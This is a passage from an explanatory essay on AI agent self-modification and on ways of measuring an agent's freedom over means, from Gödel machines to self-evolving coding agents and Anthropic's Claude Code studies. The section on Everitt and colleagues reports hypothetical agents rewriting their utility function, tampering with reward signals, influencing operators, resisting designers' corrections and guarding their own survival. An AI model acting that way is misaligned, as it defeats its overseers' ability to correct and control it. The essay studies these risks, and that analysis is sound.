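The program begins with two parts. One acts in the world, and may be an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which generates possible rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them. It reasons from axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

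u(rewrite now) > u(leave the program as it is)

Here *u* is the utility the machine can expect over the rest of its life, such as its total future reward, after allowing for the time it spends computing.

If a Gödel machine leaves its program as it is, it can still rewrite it later, because the proof searcher keeps running. Suppose the machine saves a company $120,000 a year on its cloud bill. Rewrite A would raise the saving to $126,000 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher keeps running, tomorrow it will find rewrite B, which raises the saving to almost $132,000. Switching to A is therefore worse than waiting, so the inequality is false for A, and a machine with correct axioms can't prove it and won't make the change. In general, by Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the machine proves that a rewrite is worth making, making it is better than waiting for any alternative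 the searcher might find later.

The guarantee applies only to what the machine can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some useful rewrites. A real machine would also miss those whose proofs took too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers often adopt changes they have tested but not proved useful, and many of them work.

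The machine can rewrite itself but has little freedom to change its goal. A later summary, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), describes the utility function as arbitrary and "user-defined". The machine may replace this function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one, the same reasoning as in the finality argument. But it may delete nearly everything else. In an environment that most rewards repeating one action as fast as possible, it might prove that it should discard its own proof searcher.

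### Which agents would change their own goals?

The Gödel machine judges each rewrite by the goal it has at the time. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked what agents would do if they judged rewrites in other ways. In their model, every action has two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁)

The first part, *ǎₜ*, affects the world, as signing the contract does. The second, *πₜ₊₁*, is the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that picks its present policy again has not modified itself. In another version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent can make essentially any such change at any time, which deliberately overstates what real systems can do.

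Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, updates its estimate of what each action is worth as results come in. Its behaviour changes, but a rule fixed at the start determines how it will respond to every possible history. This matches the earlier notation, in which learning changes the parameters θ but not the update rule *U*.

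Suppose the cloud-bill agent gets a utility of 1 for each month in which the bill is at most $40,000 and 0 otherwise, and it meets this goal in nine months out of ten. It discovers that it can replace the goal with one that gives a utility of 1 each month whatever the bill is. It would then have no reason to act, so assume it does nothing and the bill stays at $50,000. Each month counts half as much as the one before, so the weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2. Keeping the original goal is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

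Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing the future, which give different answers in this case.

| Way of valuing | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy expected to choose later actions | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have then | Present or future (the result is the same) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 1.8 | 1.8 |
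| Realistic | The present one | The one the agent will have then | 1.8 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it expects to be perfectly satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and sends a command instead of a move. The command makes its utility function always return 1, so the program then only needs to make sure nobody reverses the change. They warn that, in the worst case, such a system would care only about its own survival and could be hard to stop.

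The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now. It therefore sees no difference between keeping its goal and replacing it, and might replace it by accident. An agent whose designers treated it as separate from its environment is likely to make this mistake. Everitt and colleagues would count even a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock as having changed its future policy.

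The realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts that its future self would otherwise stop working on the bill. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy such an agent switches to will serve the original utility function as well as its first policy would have, at least in the situations it actually reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as running the same calculations faster. So an agent that scores the future by the goal it will have then has a reason to adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies, while an agent that uses its present goal and foresees how the change would affect its behaviour does not.

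Protecting the original goal also has drawbacks. If the designers specified it wrongly, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects.

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won, and a realistic cloud-bill agent might alter the invoice it reads. The proof also assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless when an agent's rationality is limited, as it is in any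 real system. They also point out that an agent can modify itself indirectly, for example by influencing its operator.

### Systems that produce themselves

In the biological tradition, a system's own existence takes the place of an assigned goal. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, Barandiaran (2003) argues that a system must produce a self before it can give itself laws. He describes "basic autonomy" as a form of organisation in which a system controls the flow of matter and energy it needs to maintain itself.

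A living cell maintains itself in two ways. Its metabolism builds the cell's molecules, and those molecules keep the metabolism going. Biologists call a network that produces its own components autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-making". The cell also regulates its exchange with its surroundings, for instance through its membrane. A candle flame keeps its shape while matter passes through it, but it can't do anything to secure more wax.

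A cell can repair its membrane without being instructed to and without an internal description of an intact membrane to aim for. Barandiaran argues that the standard of success comes from the system itself. A process works well if it helps keep the system in existence, and no outside observer has to assign it that function. The cell can therefore reorganise itself, well or badly, without an assigned goal.

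Survival could be called the cell's goal, but it is a different kind of goal from a $40,000 bill. The company can change its figure to $45,000 and keep the same agent, whereas no principal set the cell's "goal" and the cell has no separate entry *g* that could hold another. The cell can also reorganise itself internally without changing its behaviour, for example by replacing many of its molecules.

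Barandiaran extends the idea to animals with nervous systems. An animal has to keep variables such as its blood glucose within limits, and it does so partly by restructuring how it responds to its environment. The greater its capacity for this restructuring, the more autonomous its behaviour. Help from outside, such as a parent's care, doesn't count. By that standard the cloud-bill agent has hardly any autonomy, because people maintain its servers and pay for its electricity. If it fails to lower the $50,000 bill, it keeps running as before. When it edits its own planning routine, it does so to lower the bill, not to keep itself running.

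*Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) found no agreed definition of autonomy in artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce features of living things in software and machines. The paper proposes separating behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it produces and maintains itself. Researchers who discuss behavioural autonomy tend to play down the differences between artificial and living agents, while those who discuss constitutive autonomy tend to treat them as absolute. The paper argues that the two groups only appear to disagree. Autonomy of means is a behavioural property, so a planning program can have much more of it than a bacterium, even though only the bacterium produces and maintains itself.

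### What current agents change in themselves

Today's self-modifying agents are much closer to the formal tradition, since people give them tasks and measure their scores. Researchers often call them "self-evolving" and classify them by the part that changes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent's state by four components, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories for agents that write software.

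| What changes | Category in Lin and colleagues | Category in Zhou and colleagues | What the cloud-bill agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Model | Model parameters | Train its model on plans that it has written and scored itself |
| Prompts and memory | Cognitive resources | Assets | Note that staff enlarge some servers at the end of the month |
| Tools | Execution | Assets | Save a program that lists idle servers |
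| Workflow and code | Self-design | Architecture | Tell its planning routine to skip any measure that removes the backups |

Lin and colleagues add a fifth category for changes to a whole population of agents, such as who communicates with whom. They classify a change as memory if it affects what the agent knows, and as a tool if it affects what the agent can do. For example, a note explaining how to find idle servers is memory, while a program that finds them is a tool.

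These differences affect how easily an engineer can undo a change. An engineer can delete a note or restore an earlier version of a program, but according to Lin and colleagues, nobody can precisely reverse a change that training has made to the weights. Changes to the architecture or parameters aren't necessarily better than changes to assets. Zhou and colleagues argue that they can affect more decisions, but are harder to trace to a particular lesson.

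The taxonomies disagree about how independently the agent must act. Lin and colleagues require it to decide when and what to change without human approval at each step. Zhou and colleagues let a person give feedback or approve an update the system generates. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, call evolution without human intervention an aspiration, not the current norm, and include systems that only partly achieve it.

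### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is impractical because it requires proof that a change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a new testing tool suited to a different set-up, which may only confuse a coding agent's model even though it might seem certain to help. They therefore replaced proof with experiment, and let a system rewrite its own code and test the results.

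The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a language model with frozen parameters and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Select a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
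4. Test the new agent on coding tasks.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and discard it if not.

The selection rule favours agents with high scores and few offspring. In a simplified version that divides the score by the number of offspring, an agent with a score of 40% and four offspring would get a weight of 10, while one with a score of 30% and one offspring would get 30. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection, because a change that looks unhelpful now may make a better one possible later.

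Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two sets of coding problems. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in existing software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step in which a model reviews proposed solutions. The full system outperformed both a version in which the original agent made all the changes and one that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent.

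The scores should be read with some caution because the same benchmarks were used to guide the search and to measure its success. Zhou and colleagues warn that reusing related cases this way can make adaptation to a test look like general progress. Zhang and colleagues report that the new features also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks, which partly answers this concern.

The system's models keep the same parameters throughout, and its agents can't edit the archive or the rule that selects parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds of testing.

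### When a useful change harms other tasks

An agent that improves on one kind of task may get worse at another. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three methods that change an agent's harness but not its parameters. ReasoningBank saves lessons from past tasks and retrieves the lesson from the task most similar to the new one. GEPA rewrites a shared section of the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the memory and skill files, and the code that controls the agent.

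All three methods used the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents worked through four streams, each made up of blocks of 50 training tasks. Between blocks, the stream changed the topic, the right way of working, the whole domain, or a combination of these. The researchers did not tell the agents when a new block began. After each block, they tested each agent on separate tasks from every group in the stream, including groups it had not yet seen.

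They define plasticity as the gain on a group of tasks by the end of the block that trains the agent on that group. Stability measures how much performance on the group suffers while the agent trains on other groups, before or after that block. A perfectly stable agent would score zero on stability. The table gives averages over the four streams, in percentage points.

| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Gain at the end of the stream |
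|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

All three methods helped on average, but none combined high plasticity with high stability. GEPA learned the most but lost the most, because every edit to the shared instructions applied to every later task. Meta-Harness looked stable in two of the streams partly because it rejected at least half of the candidate changes.

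The clearest case involved two groups of requests that used the same software tools. In the first, the user had left out necessary information, so the agent needed to ask for it. In the second, the user had supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. After training on the first group, GEPA's agent asked for the missing information in 29.8% of attempts, and its accuracy was 15.5 points above the starting level. After it was then trained on the second group, it asked in only 11.2% of attempts at the first group's tasks, and the accuracy gain fell to 2.5 points. The agent had replaced an instruction that suited the first group with one that suited the second.

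Some changes hurt performance on tasks the agent had not yet seen. After training on two databases, GEPA instructed the agent to explore the data before answering. On requests with missing information, the agent then tended to look things up instead of asking the user, and its accuracy was 6.8 points below the starting level. ReasoningBank kept its lessons separate, but it often retrieved the wrong one when two tasks had similar wording but needed opposite responses.

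Chen and colleagues write each change as

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, Hₜ)

where *c* is the harness, *H* is the agent's accumulated experience and *f* is the method that turns experience into an edit. The formula resembles the earlier one for learning, with the harness in place of the parameters. These agents learn by modifying themselves, so the two properties can occur in a single event. Each can still occur without the other, as in the spam filter and the just-in-time compiler.

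### Self-modification as a step in a plan

An agent free to choose its means may decide that the best next step is to change itself. The cloud-bill agent could write a program that finds idle servers, record in its memory that finance wants a forecast before it approves a contract, or train a new model to make better forecasts. Each step could help it reach the $40,000 goal, and none requires the agent to choose its own goal.

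Omohundro argued that self-improvement would serve almost any goal. A single improvement can help with everything the agent does afterwards. An agent that plans faster or makes fewer mistakes will be better at cutting bills, proving theorems or making paper clips.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year lifetime that might spend the first ten years building faster hardware. Suppose its reward is proportional to its speed and it gets none while building. Then 90 years at the new speed bring more total reward than 100 at the old one if the new hardware is more than about 11% faster.

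The benefit depends on how much work remains. If the cloud-bill agent needs two hours to write a program that saves it 25 minutes a month, it recovers that time in the fifth month. If the company wants only one month's bill cut, writing the program wastes time. Schmidhuber's machine that discards its proof searcher is another exception, since it does better by becoming simpler. Omohundro's argument therefore gives a reason to expect self-improvement from capable agents with long tasks, but an agent also needs the access and skill to improve itself.

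Choosing a plan can also look like self-modification when a machine stores its plans as part of its program, because every change of plan then changes the code. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that controls an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. If its policy doesn't include a trip to the supermarket, the machine can prove that it should rewrite the policy so that the agent leaves now, and work out the route later. Most people would say that the agent had decided to go shopping.

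Everitt and colleagues write each action as two separate choices, what the agent does in the world (*ǎₜ*) and which policy it uses next (*πₜ₊₁*). If its designers allow only one policy, the agent can still choose freely among actions in the world, so it has autonomy of means without self-modification. When several policies are available, changing policy becomes another means of pursuing the principal's goal. Replacing the stored goal is usually not such a means, because the agent then works towards something else.

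The overlap is larger in AI research because the task is to improve AI. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a small working example of AI doing AI research, people chose the benchmarks, the underlying models and the number of cycles, while the agents chose which weakness to work on and how to fix it. The agents therefore had considerable autonomy of means, and the means they chose were changes to agents like themselves. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that also rewrite their own training procedures and train new models, but left this out of the experiment because of its cost and complexity.

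An agent that improves an AI system isn't always modifying itself. Zhou and colleagues distinguish changes to the software an agent is working on from changes to the agent. If the cloud-bill agent trained a forecasting model for another department, the model would be a product of its work, like a report, but it would become part of the agent if it took over the agent's own forecasting. When a successor replaces the whole agent, the old parameters may still exist unchanged on a disk, just as each parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine remains in the archive. A practical test is therefore to compare the system that does the job afterwards with the one that did it before.

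### Where to draw the line

Three tests could separate a change that is only a step in the current task from one that remakes the agent: whether the change lasts, whether it affects later tasks, and whether the principal authorised it. The table applies the first two to steps the cloud-bill agent might take.

| Step | Part of the agent afterwards? | Lasts beyond the task? | Affects later tasks? |
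|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a program to find idle servers, then deletes it | No | No | No |
| Saves the program but never uses it again | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saves the program and uses it every month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signs the one-year contract | No | Yes | Yes |

The contract shows why neither test is enough alone. It limits what the agent can do for a year, but it changes the company's account, not the agent. Zhou and colleagues therefore first require that an update affect an identifiable component of the agent.

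**Some definitions require the change to last.** Lin and colleagues count only changes that persist across sessions, and Gao and colleagues exclude the temporary effects of an instruction. Engineers can check persistence fairly easily by extending the before-and-after comparison of parameters to the agent's stored files. The test is less clear when a task runs for weeks, because an agent like Live-SWE-Agent might write a tool on the first day and use it until the end. If the agent then deleted the tool, Lin and colleagues' condition would exclude it, whereas Zhou and colleagues would accept its reuse within the same task.

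**Whether the change affects later tasks** is closer to what a principal cares about, but harder to establish. Somebody has to give the changed agent and an unchanged copy the same new tasks and compare the results. Even then, an effect may appear only on a kind of task nobody included. Zhou and colleagues also require that later performance improve. That is reasonable for deciding whether an agent has evolved successfully, but too strict as a definition of self-modification, because an agent that damages its own memory has also modified itself.

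Authorisation determines whether a self-modification was among the means the principal left open, not whether it took place. If two identical agents save the same program, one with the company's permission and one without, both have changed in the same way. An instruction to cut this month's bill leaves the plan to the agent, and a temporary program falls easily within that plan. A lasting edit to the agent's instructions is harder to justify on the same basis, because it may also change how the agent answers customers next month, and the company delegated only the bill.

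## How can freedom over means be measured?

How much of a plan an agent decided for itself depends on how many courses of action would have served the goal, and on whether anyone else helped choose between them. Most published measures of autonomy record something easier to observe, such as how often a person gets involved or how long the agent runs.

### Levels named after the user's role

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels and name each after the user's role. In their examples, the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level and receives the same request. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

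| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Leaves the planning to the user, suggests search queries and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, shares out the tasks, and lets the user take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work itself, but asks for the user's preferences and expertise along the way |
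| 4 | Approver | Shows its plan without asking for comments, and contacts the user only for things such as passwords or a final sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself, while the user can only read the logs or press an emergency off-switch |

The example supports the claim that autonomy can be a design decision separate from capability, since the same agent could work at any level. The scale also partly shows who chooses the means, because planning passes from the user at level 1 to the agent at level 3. Above level 3, the agent always makes the plan, and the levels differ mainly in how rarely it consults the user.

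The user's role is a poor measure of freedom over means when the work leaves little to choose, as with the monthly script that deletes snapshots and shrinks servers. Feng and colleagues expect a level 5 agent to make plans, which would exclude the script, but the user's role alone would not exclude it. An agent could work for hours through a 300-step checklist that its developer wrote, and its user would have nothing to do but watch.

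Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent attempts a set of tasks with a user available to help. If it succeeds often enough alone, it is at level 5. If not, the user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the required success rate. For example, if the required rate is 80%, an agent that completes 60% of the tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice would be at level 3.

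This procedure measures the least help an agent needs, so it does not fully separate autonomy from capability. A weaker model in the same harness would need more help and be assigned a lower autonomy level, even though it had the same freedom.

### A separate scale for complicated goals

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come close to autonomy of means in their definition. They say that AI agents can determine and carry out sequences of action without step-by-step guidance. Their scale, which they adapted from the one that engineers use for self-driving cars, measures something slightly different:

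- **A.0, none:** the system acts only as its principal dictates.
- **A.1, restricted:** it performs a single automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- **A.2, partial:** it performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control.
- **A.3, intermediate:** it performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- **A.4, high:** it performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others.
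- **A.5, full:** it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

These levels combine how much of the work a system does with how closely someone supervises it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the ability to break a goal into subgoals on a separate scale, called goal complexity, which runs from zero to five. At level three, an agent can divide a goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly. At level four, it can balance and sequence many difficult subgoals, and at level five it can also interpret underspecified objectives and generate its own goal structures.

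Much of what the cloud-bill agent does when it composes a plan would therefore count towards goal complexity rather than autonomy. But goal complexity, like Chan and colleagues' underspecification, describes what an agent can do rather than which choices its principal has left to it. The agent's position on both scales therefore doesn't show who chose this month's plan.

### Who turns the goal into tasks?

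*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for supply chains that follows the choice of means more closely. A human owns the goal at all five levels, which differ in the stage of the work for which the agent takes primary responsibility.

| Level | Agent takes primary responsibility from | In the cloud-bill case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Execution | Carries out tasks that the company has listed |
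| 2 | Task formation | Receives "sign the contract" as a subgoal and works out the tasks |
| 3 | Goal decomposition | Decides which savings will add up to the $10,000 cut |
| 4–5 | Goal interpretation | Also decides whether "bill" means the invoice or the cost of the service |

Trumpler and colleagues then turn the framework into a number that software can compute from a log of tasks:

IR = N_I / N

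CR = N_C / N

AS = w₁ · IR + w₂ · (1 − CR)

*N* is the total number of tasks, *N_I* the number that the agent generated itself, and *N_C* the number on which it consulted somebody. *IR* is the initiative rate and *CR* the consultation rate. The autonomy score, *AS*, combines these two rates using weights that add up to 1. An organisation can set the weights to suit its work.

Suppose the company asks only for a $40,000 bill. The agent creates seven tasks of its own, for a total of eight, and consults finance on two. Its initiative rate is 7/8 and its consultation rate is 2/8, so with equal weights it scores 0.81. The next month, the company orders it to sign the contract and delete the snapshots. The agent splits each order into three smaller tasks, such as finding the snapshots and checking their dates, and consults nobody. Six of its eight tasks are its own, and it scores 0.88.

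The score rose even though the company had taken over the choice of plan. The score counts every task equally, so an agent that splits its orders into many small tasks can outscore one that makes the main decision. A log could correct for this if it also recorded which tasks had real alternatives.

Trumpler and colleagues tested their score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another with long delays. Language-model agents played all four companies for ten simulated weeks. The researchers varied one company's instructions at a time, using five versions that ranged from leaving every decision to the user to working entirely alone, and kept the other companies at the middle level. They ran each version 12 times per company, for a total of 240 runs.

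The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 but clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and about €7 higher for the retailer. Costs for the factory and the wholesaler showed no statistically significant trend. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy and capability are separate dimensions, and that more autonomy isn't always better.

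The experiment is less informative about freedom over means. To keep the runs comparable, the researchers replaced the user with a function that approved every request. Asking for permission therefore lowered an agent's score without giving anyone else influence over its plan.

### Reading the code instead of running the agent

A developer can also examine an agent before anyone uses it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring the harness's code, which is cheaper than running the agent and avoids the risk of harm during the test. They tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The last column of the table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

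| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the machine it runs on | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of interactions | No limit on interactions | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
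| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which the researchers call substantial. Agreement was lowest on which actions an application could take, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

Orchestration is the attribute closest to freedom over means, and the ratings show that it can vary separately from human involvement. Composio, one of the ten applications, received the lower orchestration rating even though it never consults its user, while GPT-Academic always consults its user and received the higher one.

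However, the evidence is weaker than the labels suggest. The raters judged orchestration mainly by a setting that limits how many rounds of messages the agents may exchange. A limit of zero or one counted as a fixed order, and no limit counted as the highest autonomy. But this setting doesn't show whether agents choose their own steps, since an agent can invent a whole plan in one round or repeat the same prescribed step for a thousand rounds.

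Cihon and colleagues also reproduce a more promising scale from the developers of LangChain, another framework. It classifies systems by who determines the steps and the available actions. In a "chain", people specify each action and the model only produces the outputs. In a "router", the model chooses one action from a list that people wrote, and in a "state machine" it does so repeatedly. At the top of the scale, the available actions are unlimited. As a router, the cloud-bill agent could pick one of its four measures. As a state machine, it could combine them into any of the 16 plans, and at the top level it could write its own program to shut down the test servers at night.

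A reader of the code can tell what the developer permitted but not what the company asked for, since the same harness can receive open or closed instructions. Feng and colleagues raise the related objection that code inspection doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

### Run lengths, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides evidence about real interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, researchers could follow whole sessions. The public API, through which customers connect their own software to Anthropic's models, gave a wider view of how people use agents, but the researchers could see only individual tool calls, such as a command to run a program or send a message.

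Researchers studying Claude Code measured how long the agent worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. They also recorded how often users interrupted it and how often they let it act without approving each step.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | From under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
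| Sessions with full automatic approval | Roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% among users with about 10 sessions, around 9% among experienced users |

The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model. The researchers infer that capability alone doesn't explain the growth, and suggest that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday.

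Anthropic interprets the approval and interruption rates, which may seem to contradict each other, as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Either rate alone would give a misleading picture of how much control users had kept.

Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Turns get shorter when a model runs faster or divides the work among several agents, even if it has as much freedom as before. Turn length is a worse proxy for freedom over means, because an agent can spend 45 minutes running tests in an order the user dictated, or 45 seconds choosing the database on which a whole product will depend.

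The API data show a similar mismatch. Claude rated 998,481 tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, giving low scores when the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high scores when it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged the ratings. Automated checks on the health of a computer system scored 8.0, sending meeting reminders 7.6, and trading cryptocurrencies for profit 7.7. A trader can choose among many strategies, while a meeting reminder usually leaves little to decide beyond the wording. The ratings make more sense as a measure of whether somebody was directing the agent at the time. Anthropic treats them as useful for comparison but not as precise measurements.

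The reasons for stopping are a closer measure of the choice of means. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches (35% of these stops). In those cases the agent had found several means and returned the decision to the user. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). This category combines new facts with orders to change the plan. Barber and Martin, whose measure of autonomy depends on who takes part in the decision, would separate the two.

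### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of task difficulty called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In February, Anthropic quoted a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since exceeded. The figure can easily be mistaken for a measure of autonomy, but it doesn't measure how long the model runs, since the model may finish the task much faster than a human.

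The time a task takes a person doesn't measure how freely an agent can choose its method. Suppose a skilled engineer needs five hours to move 200 databases by following a manual that prescribes every command. An agent that does this job has completed a five-hour task without choosing anything. Deciding how to cut the cloud bill might take an accountant 20 minutes, yet the agent has 11 plans to choose from. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly mention this kind of measurement under goal complexity, as a rough guide to how long a plan a system can carry out.

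Time horizons are still relevant to how much latitude is useful. Few people can write down every step of a long and unfamiliar task in advance, so delegating one usually means letting the model choose steps itself. A principal has little reason to do that if the model can't complete the task. Anthropic uses both kinds of evidence to argue that users give models less latitude than the models could handle. It also warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR tests models in an idealised setting with no human interaction and no real consequences.

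### Counting decisions

A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), directly examines who decided what in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered matters such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

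On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The study sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

Choosing an approach counts as planning, so the division between planning and execution doesn't quite match the one between goals and means. In the cloud-bill case, the $40,000 target and the decision to reach it through a contract would both be planning decisions, although only the target is a goal. Claude's 80% share of execution decisions therefore doesn't mean that it chose 80% of the means, because users made some of the largest choices of method.

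In the same data, the amount of work Claude did without interruption was only loosely related to its share of the decisions. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions. But it still took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, so it could work through a series of steps alone even when someone else had decided most of them.

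Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which leaves room for many errors. The study also leaves out sessions with no user present, where agents may have had more freedom. A simple share of decisions also gives choosing a file the same weight as choosing an architecture.

### Measuring the choice in bits

A different approach begins with how uncertain the plan is before the agent acts. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made what they call a "tentative proposal" for a measure of autonomy:

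I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | E)

Here *Sₙ* is the system's present state, *Sₙ₊₁* its next state, and *E* the history of its environment. Mutual information, *I*, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure is high if the system's present state helps predict its next one even for an observer who already knows the environment's history.

The following version adapts the original formula to plans. Let *P* be the plan the cloud-bill agent carries out and *G* the company's instruction, including anything it forbids. *S* is the agent's own assessment of its options, such as a ranking it records before acting.

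Uncertainty about the plan is its entropy, *H*. As *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains, entropy is the average amount of information needed to determine the value of a random variable. If *p* is the probability of each plan, then

H(P|G) = −Σ p log₂ p

The unit of entropy is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eleven of the 16 plans reach the target. If the agent is equally likely to choose any of them, the entropy is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. If the company forbids the agent to switch off the backups, three plans remain and the entropy falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A closed instruction leaves only one plan, so the entropy is 0 bits.

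Variety alone is misleading, however. A program that numbers the 11 plans and throws an eleven-sided die also has an entropy of 3.46 bits, but it doesn't choose a plan for any reason. The remedy is to subtract the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the agent's assessment:

I(P; S | G) = H(P|G) − H(P|G, S)

| System | H(P\|G) | H(P\|G, S) | I(P; S \| G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent whose assessment fixes the plan | 3.46 | 0 | 3.46 |
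| The same agent, with backups protected | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Agent that decides only whether to keep the backups, then picks at random | 3.46 | 2.61 | 0.85 |
| Program that throws a die | 3.46 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Agent with a closed instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The die scores zero because its result is independent of any assessment, and independent variables carry no information about each other. The agent in the third row gets an intermediate score because its assessment rules out either the eight plans that switch off the backups or the three that keep them, and it then picks at random from the remaining plans.

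This worked case is an illustration, not a measurement of a real agent. It assumes that:

- the four measures are the only ones available, and the agent considers only plans that reach the target;
- the agent's assessment varies from run to run, so that each permitted plan comes out equally often;
- an observer can read the assessment before the agent acts, and the record is accurate;
- *G* includes every instruction that anyone gave the agent;
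- every difference between plans matters equally.

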